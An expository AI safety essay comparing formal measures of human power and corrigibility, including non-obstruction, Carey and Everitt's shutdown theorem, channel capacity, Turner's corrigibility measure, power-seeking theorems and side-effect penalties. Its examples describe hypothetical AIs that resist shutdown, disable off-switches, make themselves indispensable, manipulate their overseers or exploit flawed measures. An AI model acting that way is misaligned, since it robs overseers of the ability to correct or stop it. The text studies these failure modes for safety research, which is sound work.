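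Non-obstruction in effect evaluates an AI under the weights that make it look worst. The AI that raises attainable utility by 0.5 for one goal and lowers it by 0.2 for another reduces power only if the second goal has more than 5/7 (about 71%) of the weight. Designers who are sure that the second goal deserves less than that could accept the AI, but they would then be relying on weights again.

The test has some advantages over an average. Listing the same goal seven times doesn't change the result, and the goals don't need a common scale, because multiplying all the scores for one goal by ten doesn't change whether that goal loses.

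However, non-obstruction doesn't rank the AIs that fail it. In the town with one vacant plot, Expand and Decide both obstruct somebody, so the test gives no reason to prefer either.

### Trimming the set

If S contains every goal that anyone can describe, hardly any AI passes. Suppose an AI cuts down a tree without being asked. Someone who wanted the tree still standing next spring could have had that with the AI off, but now can't. Every irreversible act an AI takes on its own initiative defeats some goal in this way. An AI that cuts down trees only on request avoids this loss, but it still uses electricity that nobody can get back. Even an AI that does nothing defeats the goal that nobody ever switch on an AI.

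Designers can respond by allowing losses of up to a small amount ε. Power then falls by at most ε under any distribution, by the same argument as before. But choosing a scale for each goal's scores is now a way of weighting the goals. If ε is 1 and the designers score the library from 0 to 1 and the garden from 0 to 100, the AI may destroy the library but must leave the garden almost untouched.

Small losses can also accumulate. If designers compare each update of an AI only with the previous version, a hundred updates that each reduce a goal's attainment by 0.01 will all pass, although together they reduce it by 1. A small tolerance also doesn't help if one of the possible goals is that nobody ever switches on an AI, because switching one on defeats that goal completely in one step.

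So the designers have to remove some goals from S, which requires judging what people might want. If they remove "keep the nettles" because they think nobody likes nettles, the AI can clear them without asking, and a neighbour who grows them for butterflies has no protection.

Leaving out one goal can affect these measures more than it affects an average. With a thousand equally weighted goals scored from 0 to 1, removing one goal shifts the measured change in power by about 0.002 at most. Under non-obstruction, removing the same goal can change the result from fail to pass.

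The result also depends on how specific the goals in S are. If an AI converts the brass band's rehearsal room into a better choir hall, the goal "make music" may become easier to achieve while "play in a brass band" becomes harder. The AI then passes if S contains only the broad goal, but fails if S includes the narrow one.

### What Carey and Everitt's proof requires

Carey and Everitt analyse non-obstruction for shutdown. In their model, the AI first makes a decision that may influence the human's request, then decides whether to obey it. Shutdown is separate from the decision to obey, because the AI might have set up other programs that keep running without it.

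Their theorem equates obedience and vigilance with non-obstruction under changes that leave a vigilant human vigilant. The proof that obedience and vigilance imply non-obstruction is short. An obedient AI stops when ordered to, whatever the human values. After any permitted change, the human still requests shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse, and the AI still complies, so the human does at least as well as if the AI had shut down.

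The other half uses specially constructed goals. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the human orders a shutdown and the AI ignores it. Shutdown is worth 0 to her, and the AI's help is worth at most 10. Carey and Everitt give her a new goal that is the same as before except that it scores disobedience at −α. With α = 1,000, the 1% chance of disobedience subtracts 10 from her expected score. The AI's help in the other 99% of cases adds at most 9.9, so she would have done better with the AI shut down. They use a similar penalty to detect an AI that lets the human's vigilance lapse.

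Removing goals from the set therefore weakens the theorem. If designers dismissed penalties above 100 as unrealistic, an AI that gave help worth 10 could disobey 1% of the time and still pass. The proof needs extreme goals, which are the ones designers would be most tempted to leave out.

The theorem also doesn't rule out an AI that makes itself indispensable. For example, it might rewire a house so that the pipes freeze if it stops, giving the owner a utility of −100, while its ordinary running makes the house slightly uncomfortable, giving a utility of −10. Keeping it on is better than shutting it down, although the owner was better off before it arrived. Carey and Everitt therefore add a condition called caution, which requires that the human's expected utility be at least 0, their neutral level, if the AI is shut down. They prove that if an AI is obedient, cautious and keeps its human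 vigilant, the human's expected utility is also at least 0 while the AI is running.

One proposal is to use obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints, so that the AI could pursue any task reward, but only through policies that satisfy all three. This needs no distribution over goals, but vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. Obedience doesn't refer to it, but requires a definition of shutdown, which is harder to give for a system that runs an electricity network than for a chatbot.

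### Channel capacity

Channel capacity is the most information that can pass from one variable to another. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed it, under the name "empowerment", as a measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. The calculation starts from mutual information, which is how much a person's action A tells an observer about a later state S of the world:

**I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S given A).**

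H(S) is the observer's uncertainty about the state, in bits, and H(S given A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the action. The channel capacity is the highest value of I(A; S) across all probability distributions over the actions.

Suppose a panel has three buttons. The first always lights a red lamp, the second a green lamp, and the third one of the two at random. If a woman presses each button a third of the time, each lamp lights half the time, so H(S) is 1 bit. Knowing which button she pressed removes all uncertainty about the lamp unless it was the third, so H(S given A) is 1/3 of a bit and the mutual information is 2/3 of a bit. If she presses the first two buttons equally often and never the third, the mutual information rises to 1 bit, which is the channel capacity.

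This measure contains a distribution over actions instead of goals, and the maximisation determines it. The distribution needn't resemble anything the person does. If the woman only ever presses the third button, she has no influence over the lamps, but the channel capacity is still 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham comment that the maximising policy "has no real use".

Channel capacity depends on how many results a person can reliably bring about, whether or not anyone wants them. In the town with the vacant plot, the principal's attempts to build fail a quarter of the time. Leave gives a capacity of 0.75 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.19 bits, Expand gives 0.75 × log₂ 6 ≈ 1.94 bits, and Decide gives 0 bits, so the AI would choose Expand for its six workshops. Designers who use goals can prevent this by counting the workshops as one goal. With channel capacity, designers would have to change the world model so that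 all six workshops are the same state, which would reduce Expand to 0 bits.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs a more extreme case. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can either give her seven switches unrelated to her goals while blocking all four goals, or disable the switches and let her reach whichever goal she wants.

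With the switches, she can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits. Without them, she can reach one of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none, which gives 13, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises channel capacity therefore gives her the switches, even though she then can't achieve anything she wants.

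Swapping the effects of two buttons doesn't change the channel capacity either. If a woman doesn't know about the swap and keeps pressing the button that used to work, she gets the wrong result every time. She could learn to press the other one, so in a sense she still has control. But a measure that ignores goals gives the robot no reason to tell her about the swap or to undo it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran simulations without useless switches or swapped buttons. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each, and every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked the situations once by channel capacity and once by a measure based on how well a person could attain the goals. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings. The two measures therefore often disagreed, even in conditions that favoured agreement.

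### Channel capacity and counting goals

Heitzig and Potham prove an inequality that relates channel capacity to their own measure. In the simplest case, a person makes one choice, every possible outcome counts as one goal, and she always takes the action most likely to achieve her goal. If ζ = 1, then

**channel capacity ≤ log₂ of the sum, over all outcomes s, of the highest probability of s that any action gives.**

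The right-hand side is their formula for her power. For example, if two buttons each light the wrong lamp 10% of the time, the channel capacity is 0.53 bits and her power is log₂(0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 0.85 bits. For ζ above 1, the inequality still holds if we subtract (ζ − 1) × H(S given A) from the mutual information before maximizing.

If each action has only one possible result, the two sides are equal when ζ = 1, and both are the logarithm of the number of outcomes she can bring about. An AI that maximises channel capacity then ranks situations exactly as it would if every distinguishable outcome were a goal and all goals had equal weight. Leaving goals out of the formula therefore doesn't avoid the problems of equal weighting, and choosing how finely to divide the world into states has the same effect as choosing the goals.

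The inequality can fail if people make mistakes. Suppose a man has two reliable buttons, one for each of two goals, but presses one at random whichever goal he has. He has a 1/2 chance of attaining each goal, so his power is log₂(1/2 + 1/2) = 0 bits. The channel capacity is still 1 bit, because he *could* have used the buttons properly. Heitzig and Potham note that, for the same reason, an AI that maximises channel capacity has no incentive to ask people to confirm their orders.

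### Turner's measure of corrigibility

In a 2021 post, *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, Alexander Turner applied channel capacity to corrections of the AI itself. The measure is the most information that can pass from the human's current policy to the AI's policy at a later time n:

**corrigibility = maximum of I(human's policy now; AI's policy at time n).**

The maximum is over all probability distributions on the policies that the human can think of and carry out. For example, if she can reliably get the AI to adopt any of eight policies, the score is 3 bits. The score is 0 bits if the AI disables the terminal that she would use to reprogram it, or if it manipulates her into installing the same policy regardless of what she wants. An AI does not raise its score by copying her movements, because its policy stays the same.

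The measure captures part of the ordinary idea of corrigibility, but it does not measure whether the corrections are the ones people want. An AI that always adopts the opposite of the policy the human specifies still gets the maximum score. An AI can also score highly if it kills the human after receiving her instructions and then changes its policy as she asked. Turner offers the formula as a measure of one aspect of corrigibility and calls it "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against".

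Taking the maximum creates another loophole. *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* points out that the most informative distribution could consist of policies that no human would follow. An AI might accept any change, but only from people who first walk into a torture chamber. It could also let people rewrite its behaviour in situations that will never arise.

Another reader imagined a situation with 10³⁰ good policies for the AI and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. An AI that lets people choose among only the bad policies scores about 166 bits, while one that lets them choose among only the good policies scores about 100. The reader suggested giving more weight to changes that people care about, using either human utility or a prior over the changes they might want. This would fix the example, but the measure would again need a distribution over goals.

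### Tests with people and simulated people

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested whether an assistant could help people by increasing their control over their surroundings. In a gridworld, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and an assistant that couldn't see the person's goal could move them. One version of the assistant tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. Another moved blocks so as to increase the number of distinct states that the blocks and the person could end up in. These are the results over 100 trials with the person trapped in the centre of the grid:

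| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases the number of reachable states | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred goals sometimes pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither moved again. The assistant that counted states avoided this but took longer. So leaving out goals helped when the assistant's list of goals was wrong or very long, and hurt when the list was short and correct. The task didn't test whether the assistant would favour useless options, because freeing the person also opened the way to the goal.

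Du and colleagues also recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot shared the controls but couldn't see the flags. Each person played 50 rounds with an ordinary copilot and 50 with one that received a bonus for keeping the craft controllable. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that received the bonus.

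This is a large improvement, but it isn't a test of channel capacity alone. Calculating the capacity would have taken too long, so Du and colleagues instead used the variance of the craft's final position over ten random simulated flights. The copilot's main reward also depended on landing in the right place. When they made the bonus too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, since a hovering craft is stable and easy to control. Players rated their control higher on average when the copilot had the bonus, 4.7 against 3.6 out of 7, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

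*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaced channel capacity with effective empowerment. This is the mutual information between what a person does now and the state of the world a random number of steps later, summed over time with later moments counting for less. The calculation uses the person's actual behaviour instead of maximising over hypothetical behaviour. Assistants trained with this measure did better than those trained with earlier methods on harder versions of Du and colleagues' gridworld, and the method also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

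Using actual behaviour prevents an AI from earning credit for options that nobody would take. But it makes the score depend on people's habits, which brings back the incentive that Max Harms wanted to remove by fixing the goal distribution in advance. If Alice always gets the dinner she orders, the mutual information between her order and her dinner is 0.47 bits when she orders pizza 90% of the time and cake otherwise, but 1 bit when she orders each equally often. Channel capacity doesn't have this problem, because it is 1 bit whatever Alice usually orders.

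Training with effective empowerment needs no weights on goals, but the proof that it helps people does rely on a goal distribution. The proof shows that, over a long enough horizon, increasing effective empowerment raises a lower bound on people's average reward. It assumes that people's reward functions are uniformly distributed over all the ways of dividing a fixed total among the states of the world.

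Later work has tested the approach with more people and in other settings. Yang and colleagues, whose assistants often disempowered bystanders, also used effective empowerment. In one example, the bystander's actions lead to different futures under the reference assistant, but they all lead to the same future once the assistant has learned to help the user.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write. The assistant learns to fill in predictable text and leave the rest to the person. The reasoning is that writing predictable text gives a person little influence over the future, because the text can't carry more information about the future than there is uncertainty about what the text will be. A separate language model estimates how predictable the text is, so the assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants to write.

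Unpredictable text isn't always important, though. A temporary variable's name may be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does. A predictable choice can also matter a great deal. Nearly everyone leaves automatic backups on, so an assistant that fills in predictable text could leave them on for the rare person who has a good reason to turn them off.

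## What the theorems about random rewards and power show

Designers could worry less about how they weight people's possible goals if some options gave people more power under nearly any weights. Turner and colleagues proved something close to this for POWER, their measure of how well an agent could do on average across a distribution of reward functions. They used their theorems to argue that most goals would lead an AI system to resist shutdown. The same mathematics applies when the random goals belong to the principal, but designers can learn much less from it about which options to give people.

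### A fork in the road

An agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to a single outcome, and the right branch leads to a choice among n outcomes. If we draw a reward for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution, the best of the n + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be any of them. Going right is therefore optimal with probability

**n/(n + 1).**

This is 2/3 with two outcomes on the right and 9/10 with nine. The shape of the distribution makes no difference, because only the order of the rewards matters.

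The agent's POWER does depend on the shape of the reward distribution. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, POWER is 1/2 on the left and, by coincidence, n/(n + 1) again on the right. But if each reward were 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise, POWER would be 0.99 on the left, and extra outcomes could add at most 0.01.

Turner and colleagues wanted a result for every distribution, including those that put all the weight on one reward function. The right branch can't have more power under all of them, since a reward function that is positive only for the left outcome gives the left branch more power. So they counted permutations, the ways of assigning the same rewards to different outcomes.

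*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can have a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so twice as many assignments favour staying alive as dying. With n fruits, n times as many assignments would favour staying alive.

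We can permute a whole distribution in the same way, by changing which outcomes get which rewards. The theorem is that, among the permutations of any distribution, at least as many give the right branch more power as give the left branch more. In the proof, whenever a permutation gives the left branch more power, swapping the rewards of the left outcome and one particular outcome on the right gives the right branch more. Different permutations stay different after the swap, so those that favour the left can't outnumber those that favour the right.

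This claim is about most permutations of a distribution, and the distribution we started with may be an exception. If all the weight is on a reward function that gives reward only for the left outcome, the right branch has more power in n of the n + 1 permutations, but it has no power in the original distribution.

If permuting a distribution doesn't change it, there is only one version to count, so the result holds for that distribution outright. Independent draws from a single distribution have this symmetry. For other distributions, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they count every permutation equally, although some may be more likely to occur than others.

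### Symmetry in the environment

The theorem also requires a symmetry in the environment. The options on the right must contain a copy of the options on the left, meaning that we can swap the labels of some pairs of states so that everything the agent could do on the left matches something it could do on the right.

In the main example, an agent can enter a shutdown state, a left room or a right room, and can't come back. Each room has two states. In the right room the agent can stay in either, but in the left room it can stay in only one and has to keep leaving the other. If the agent cares almost as much about later rewards as about immediate ones, and rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, its POWER is 0.5 in shutdown, about 0.58 in the left room and 0.67 in the right room. The right room contains a copy of the left room, and both contain a copy of the shutdown state. So for most permutations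 of any distribution, the right room gives the agent at least as much power as the left room, and the left room at least as much as shutdown. (The two comparisons may hold for different permutations.)

Turner and colleagues also show that agents maximising their long-run average reward tend not to end up staying forever in any one particular state. Shutdown is usually a state the agent would stay in forever, and the agent has many alternatives to it.

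These results assume a finite number of states and an agent that can see which state it is in and acts optimally. Chance events can easily break the symmetry, because a gamble on one side may have no counterpart on the other.

The option with more power also isn't always the better choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first state gives access to three final outcomes, and the second gives quicker access to two of the same three. The first route is optimal for only a third of reward functions and is a detour for the rest, so an AI that sent its principal along it would inconvenience her two times in three.

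### Decision rules that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli replace the assumption of perfect play with a much weaker condition, retargetability. A decision rule has settings, such as a reward function. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a single rearrangement turns any settings that make it choose from the first set into settings that make it choose from the second. If n different rearrangements do this without ever producing the same settings twice, at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

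Many rules meet this condition, including foolish ones such as picking one of five opening moves at random, which avoids any particular move 80% of the time. A rule that always picks the same move, whatever its settings, is not retargetable away from that move.

Their longer example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game about collecting treasure from a series of dangerous rooms. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so putting a reward elsewhere couldn't make it leave. An algorithm that explores better can be retargeted. If it stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than a sword further on, swapping the two values makes it go to the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so have stronger tendencies to keep options open.

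The direction of the tendency depends on what the rewards are for. One of the game's five opening moves is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the player dies after any other move. If the rewards are for the moves themselves, four times as many permutations favour the fatal moves as favour the ladder. If the rewards are for what the player can reach later, most permutations favour the ladder, because a living player can reach more. Designers of a corrigibility measure make the same choice when they decide whether the principal's possible goals concern what she does or what happens afterwards.

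Retargetability is desirable in a principal because she has some control if, and only if, a change in her goals changes what she brings about. The theorem doesn't apply to a principal who gets the same result whatever she wants, whether because of habit or because an AI is steering her.

### When the random goals are the principal's

An AI that runs a snowplough has time to clear only one of two roads before a holiday weekend. The left road leads to the village where the principal's family lives, and the right road leads to nine car parks. She will then drive wherever she likes along the cleared road. The table shows her power under three goal distributions.

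| Goal distribution | Left road: the village | Right road: nine car parks |
|---|---|---|
| Each place gets its own random score | 0.5 | **0.9** |
| All the car parks share one random score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on reaching the village, 0.1 divided equally among the car parks | **0.9** | 0.1 |

The first distribution is symmetric, meaning that exchanging any two places leaves it unchanged. Under any symmetric distribution, her power from a reliable choice among final outcomes depends only on how many there are. The AI therefore clears the road to the car parks because there are more of them, and the calculation includes nothing else about families or car parks. To raise her power further, it would look for more places that are easy to add, and a tenth car park would raise her power as much as a second village.

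The third distribution is concentrated on something people care about, and the ranking reverses. The theorem still holds. The distribution has ten permutations, because any of the ten places could receive the weight of 0.9. In nine of them a car park receives it, and the right road scores about 0.99 against 0.01. The right road scores lower only in the tenth, which is the permutation that describes the principal.

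Adding car parks would make the vote more lopsided but no more relevant. Even with a million of them, the left road would give her more power as long as the village had over half the weight. The choice of distribution is therefore decisive. Under a symmetric distribution, the AI can find which option gives the principal more power by counting outcomes. Without that symmetry, the theorems no longer determine the answer.

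Counting remains useful for narrower comparisons. The swap argument requires the distribution to stay the same only when we exchange the outcomes being compared. If the left road led to one beach and the right road to two, and the distribution treated the three beaches alike, the right road would give her at least as much power. The designers could make the rest of the distribution as detailed and human as they liked.

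One result in the paper holds for every distribution, with no permuting. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount rate. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an AI opens a door that the principal could have opened herself in one step and can close again in one step. Her measured power changes by at most 0.01, whatever weights the designers choose. But if she can close the door and couldn't have opened it, her power may rise by much more. The weights therefore matter mainly for changes that she couldn't quickly make herself or quickly undo.

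These results assume that the principal makes the best use of her options. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where one of the player's available policies picks the winning ticket, but we wouldn't normally say the player is able to win. They also describe two rooms. The first has two outcomes that are easy to find. The second has three outcomes, but two of them each require one specific action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. An agent that plays perfectly has more power in the second room, but an agent that will never find those two actions has more power in the first. So when a measure uses a realistic model of the principal, having more options doesn't guarantee more power, even under a symmetric distribution.

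### Can options be ranked without knowing the goals?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines how far we can rank situations by power without knowing an agent's goals. To represent this ignorance, he considers every probability distribution over goals that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible goals, and gives no weight to complete indifference.

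Some comparisons hold despite this. If one situation offers every lottery over outcomes that another offers, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the available lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Staying alive, getting free information and acquiring all-purpose resources roughly fit these descriptions. For a principal, the first case is like non-obstruction, because an option that leaves open everything another option does can't be worse for any goal she might have.

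But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations correctly predicts, for every distribution that represents ignorance, which situations agents with random goals are more likely to choose.

The proof compares two kinds of influence, which we can imagine an AI offering to a principal who faces four possible outcomes. With a veto, she rules out one outcome of her choice and the other three become equally likely. With a lever, she raises the probability of one outcome of her choice to 1/2, and the other three get 1/6 each.

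| Principal's goals | Veto | Lever |
|---|---|---|
| One random outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | **1** | 0.83 |
| One random outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 0.33 | **0.5** |

The first principal is easy to please and mainly wants protection from the worst outcome, while the second is hard to please and wants help reaching the best one. Both distributions are symmetric, and slightly blurred versions of them meet all of Tarsney's conditions, yet which tool gives the principal more power depends on which distribution is used.

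This objection applies unchanged to a principal. It also shows that designers can't rely on symmetry alone to decide what to do when chance is involved. An off switch is something like a veto, and a channel for detailed instructions is more like a lever. An AI that can strengthen only one of them needs to know whether its principal would accept most outcomes or only a few.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goal, no situation is better than absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. If an AI could make its principal nearly all-powerful, doing so would therefore raise her power under practically any distribution over her possible goals, which is a problem if other people would be affected.

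Several people can have power over the same thing at once, though. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends is ordering a pizza, and each would go along with any topping that someone else suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. An AI that maximises everyone's measured power could also exploit this by making people more deferential, which would raise all their scores. No choice of goal distribution can prevent this, because the scores rise for every goal.

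### From random goals to real ones

Critics of the theorems have mostly asked whether anything about what AI systems will do follows from them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and finds only three general biases in its choices: towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and choosing acts that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

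Part of this argument is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but does not intend to spend the time it would take to try to get it. This difference matters less for a principal's power, because designers who use a corrigibility measure as an objective instruct the AI to pursue that power. The AI will try to provide options whether or not the principal would have thought them worth the trouble.

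Other points in Gallow carry over. Having more options isn't always better, because they take longer to think about and can make other people resentful. And if power means being able to pursue your own ends effectively, nobody can say what would count as power for you without knowing something about your ends. In any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour each act, so counting desires can't settle the choice without a distribution over them.

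Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five objections. The theorems support claims about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which are much weaker than the claim that an AI would seek enough power to disempower humanity. They use simple models of agents that are supposedly clever enough to disempower humanity. They leave out designers' efforts to choose good goals, they leave out moral understanding, and the threats they describe may have easy technical fixes.

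The objections about disempowering humanity, overly simple agents and moral understanding concern what an AI would want and do. They don't apply to a measure of the principal's power, because the measure doesn't predict that she will seize power. An objection similar to the one about designers does apply, because people's goals aren't random either. Nobody designed them, but upbringing, biology and other people have shaped them, so some goals are common and most possible goals are held by no one.

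The objection about easy fixes becomes more serious when the goals are the principal's. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of both rooms in the example from Turner and colleagues, so the theorem implies that most permutations favour going to Dreamland.

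Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most AI systems would choose Dreamland, designers can make them safe by offering it. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents want, and the original argument about shutdown fails too.

Dreamland would score highly on a corrigibility measure. An AI that maximises its principal's power under equal weights could put her in a vast building with thousands of nearly identical rooms and lock the front door. She can see that the rooms are much the same, but this doesn't help her, because the AI follows the measure and not her opinion. Designers could give all the rooms the same score, as with the car parks in the second row of the table, but they would then be using their own knowledge of which differences matter to people.

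Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about an agent's behaviour from permutations of its goals. An agent that gets a reward of 3 for shutting down, 2 in the left room and 1 in the right room will shut down. Most permutations of those rewards would make it do something else, but the agent has the original rewards.

Thorstad illustrates this with a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, so half of the permutations favour crime. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share to three quarters, although the man is no more dangerous than before. An AI trying to serve him would learn nothing from the count.

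Turner and colleagues anticipated some of this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so we aren't completely ignorant of an AI's goals. They reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That reply doesn't help with a principal, because her goals already exist and nobody has to specify them safely.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, respond more directly to the complaint that real goals aren't random. They assume that an agent learns a goal consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

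A learned distribution over a principal's goals raises a similar issue. Her past behaviour rules out many goals, but it may give little evidence about what she would want in situations that nobody has been in. In those situations the AI's weights could stay close to symmetric, and it would go back to counting outcomes. How often this happens depends on how well the AI generalises. For example, a woman who has never moved house has given no direct evidence about where she would like to live, but anyone who knows that she telephones her sister every evening could reasonably guess that she would like to live near her.

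Turner has expressed reservations too. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post written before the final version of the theorems, he withdrew a general claim that agents tend to seek control over the future. The claim had relied in part on a link between power and useful actions that was "a bit tautological", because both depended on the same variable. He still expected that a fully general theorem probably existed. Later, Turner and Tadepalli cautioned that a reward function may not describe what a trained agent wants. Rewards change an agent during training, but they don't ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations.

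The caution about training doesn't apply to a measure of the principal's power, because the designers choose the goals it uses and don't have to train her to have them. The worry about tautology does have a counterpart. If a principal's goal is a random draw from the designers' distribution, then raising her power under that distribution makes her better able to achieve her goal on average, by the measure's definition of power. Whether a higher score helps an actual person depends on how well the distribution describes people, which the theorems don't cover.

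## Experiments with random and informed auxiliary goals

In several experiments, AI systems that kept track of random goals did much less accidental damage than systems that ignored them, even though nobody had told them what people cared about. The best-known method is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in *Conservative Agency* (2019). They imagine a factory robot whose designers left something out of its reward function, so it breaks an expensive machine. The designers can correct the reward function the next day, but the machine stays broken. The robot should do its task while preserving its ability to do other things, since the designers may have wanted one of those things instead.

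### The penalty

The designers give the AI a task and a list of auxiliary goals. The AI doesn't pursue the auxiliary goals, but it estimates how well it could. Write Q_i(a) for the score it could reach on auxiliary goal i by taking action a now and then doing its best on that goal. Q_i(nothing) is the score it could reach if it first did nothing for one step. If the task pays R(a), the AI receives

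**R(a) − λ × (sum over i of |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)|) / (sum over i of Q_i(nothing)),**

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals, on which it could score 10, 6 and 4 after doing nothing, or 5, 6 and 7 after shoving a crate into a corner. The absolute changes are 5, 0 and 3, which total 8, and the original scores total 20. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 8/20 ≈ 0.27. This reduces a task reward of 1 for shoving the crate to 0.73, so a slightly longer route that leaves the crate alone may now give a higher reward.

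The formula penalizes a gain of 3 as much as a loss of 3, and goals with larger scores count for more.

The scores measure what the AI could achieve. They indicate what the principal could achieve only if the principal can use the AI's abilities. In the factory, the designers get what they want by giving the robot a better reward function, so they can still achieve anything the robot can still do, provided that it accepts the correction.

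For the penalty to protect what people can do themselves, the robot's ability also has to rise and fall with theirs. A smashed machine is useless to everybody, so the robot's loss is a good guide to other people's. But if the robot locks the office and keeps the only key, it can still do nearly everything it could before, so the penalty is small even though nobody else can get to their desk.

### Five small worlds

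Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. In the first, the shortest path to the robot's goal pushes a crate permanently into a corner. In the second, a person paces across the route, and the robot may bump into them. In the third, the robot will shut down before it can reach its goal unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. In the fourth, it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and it shouldn't put the vase back afterwards. In the fifth, a pallet is on its way to a person, and the robot shouldn't stop it.

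The robot had 30 auxiliary goals by default. Each goal gave every state a random score between 0 and 1, like the goals in case (a) of the town example. The table shows which agents behaved as they should.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Full method | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| No planning ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
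| Penalizes losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Compares with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Compares with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Relative reachability is an earlier method that treats each state as a goal. The five agents between the first and last rows all used random goals. They differed in how they measured change, and this difference determined whether they disabled the off-switch.

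Once shut down, the robot could score on almost no goals, so disabling the switch raises nearly all its auxiliary scores compared with doing nothing. The full method penalizes this rise, but an agent that penalizes only losses ignores it and disables the switch. A measure of the *principal's* ability would penalize disabling the switch even if it counted only losses, because doing so takes an option away from the principal.

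The agent that didn't plan ahead failed because it compared the two actions over a single step. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot stays on, and the discount rate is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the robot could still disable the switch one step later. The difference is only 1, even though the robot's later reward depends on disabling the switch. The full method simulates nine steps in which the robot mostly does nothing, so the comparison includes the shutdown.

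Almost any list of goals would give the same result, since a robot that has shut down can't pursue any of them. The off-switch test is therefore good evidence for measuring change in the right way, but it provides little evidence about which goals to measure.

Turner and colleagues also varied the number of goals in the crate world and found that five random ones were enough. They argue that if attainable utilities for different goals were unrelated, the robot would have needed an enormous number of goals before one resembled the designers' wishes. These utilities therefore probably rise and fall together, since a crate stuck in a corner, for example, makes many goals harder to achieve.

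They expected informed goals to work better where an agent can't see everything, but didn't test this. For example, designers could train a robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and use those three skills as its auxiliary goals in a more ambitious job.

### Every state as a possible task

Relative reachability comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It penalizes an AI for making states harder to reach, averaged over all states:

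**penalty = average over states s of max(reachability of s by default − reachability of s now, 0).**

A state's reachability is 1 if the AI is already in it and falls with the number of steps needed to get there. The method treats every state as a goal, weights them all equally, and measures the AI's own ability to reach them. Krakovna and colleagues describe this method and attainable utility preservation as two cases of a general formula that has a weight for each source of value. Both methods set the weights equal.

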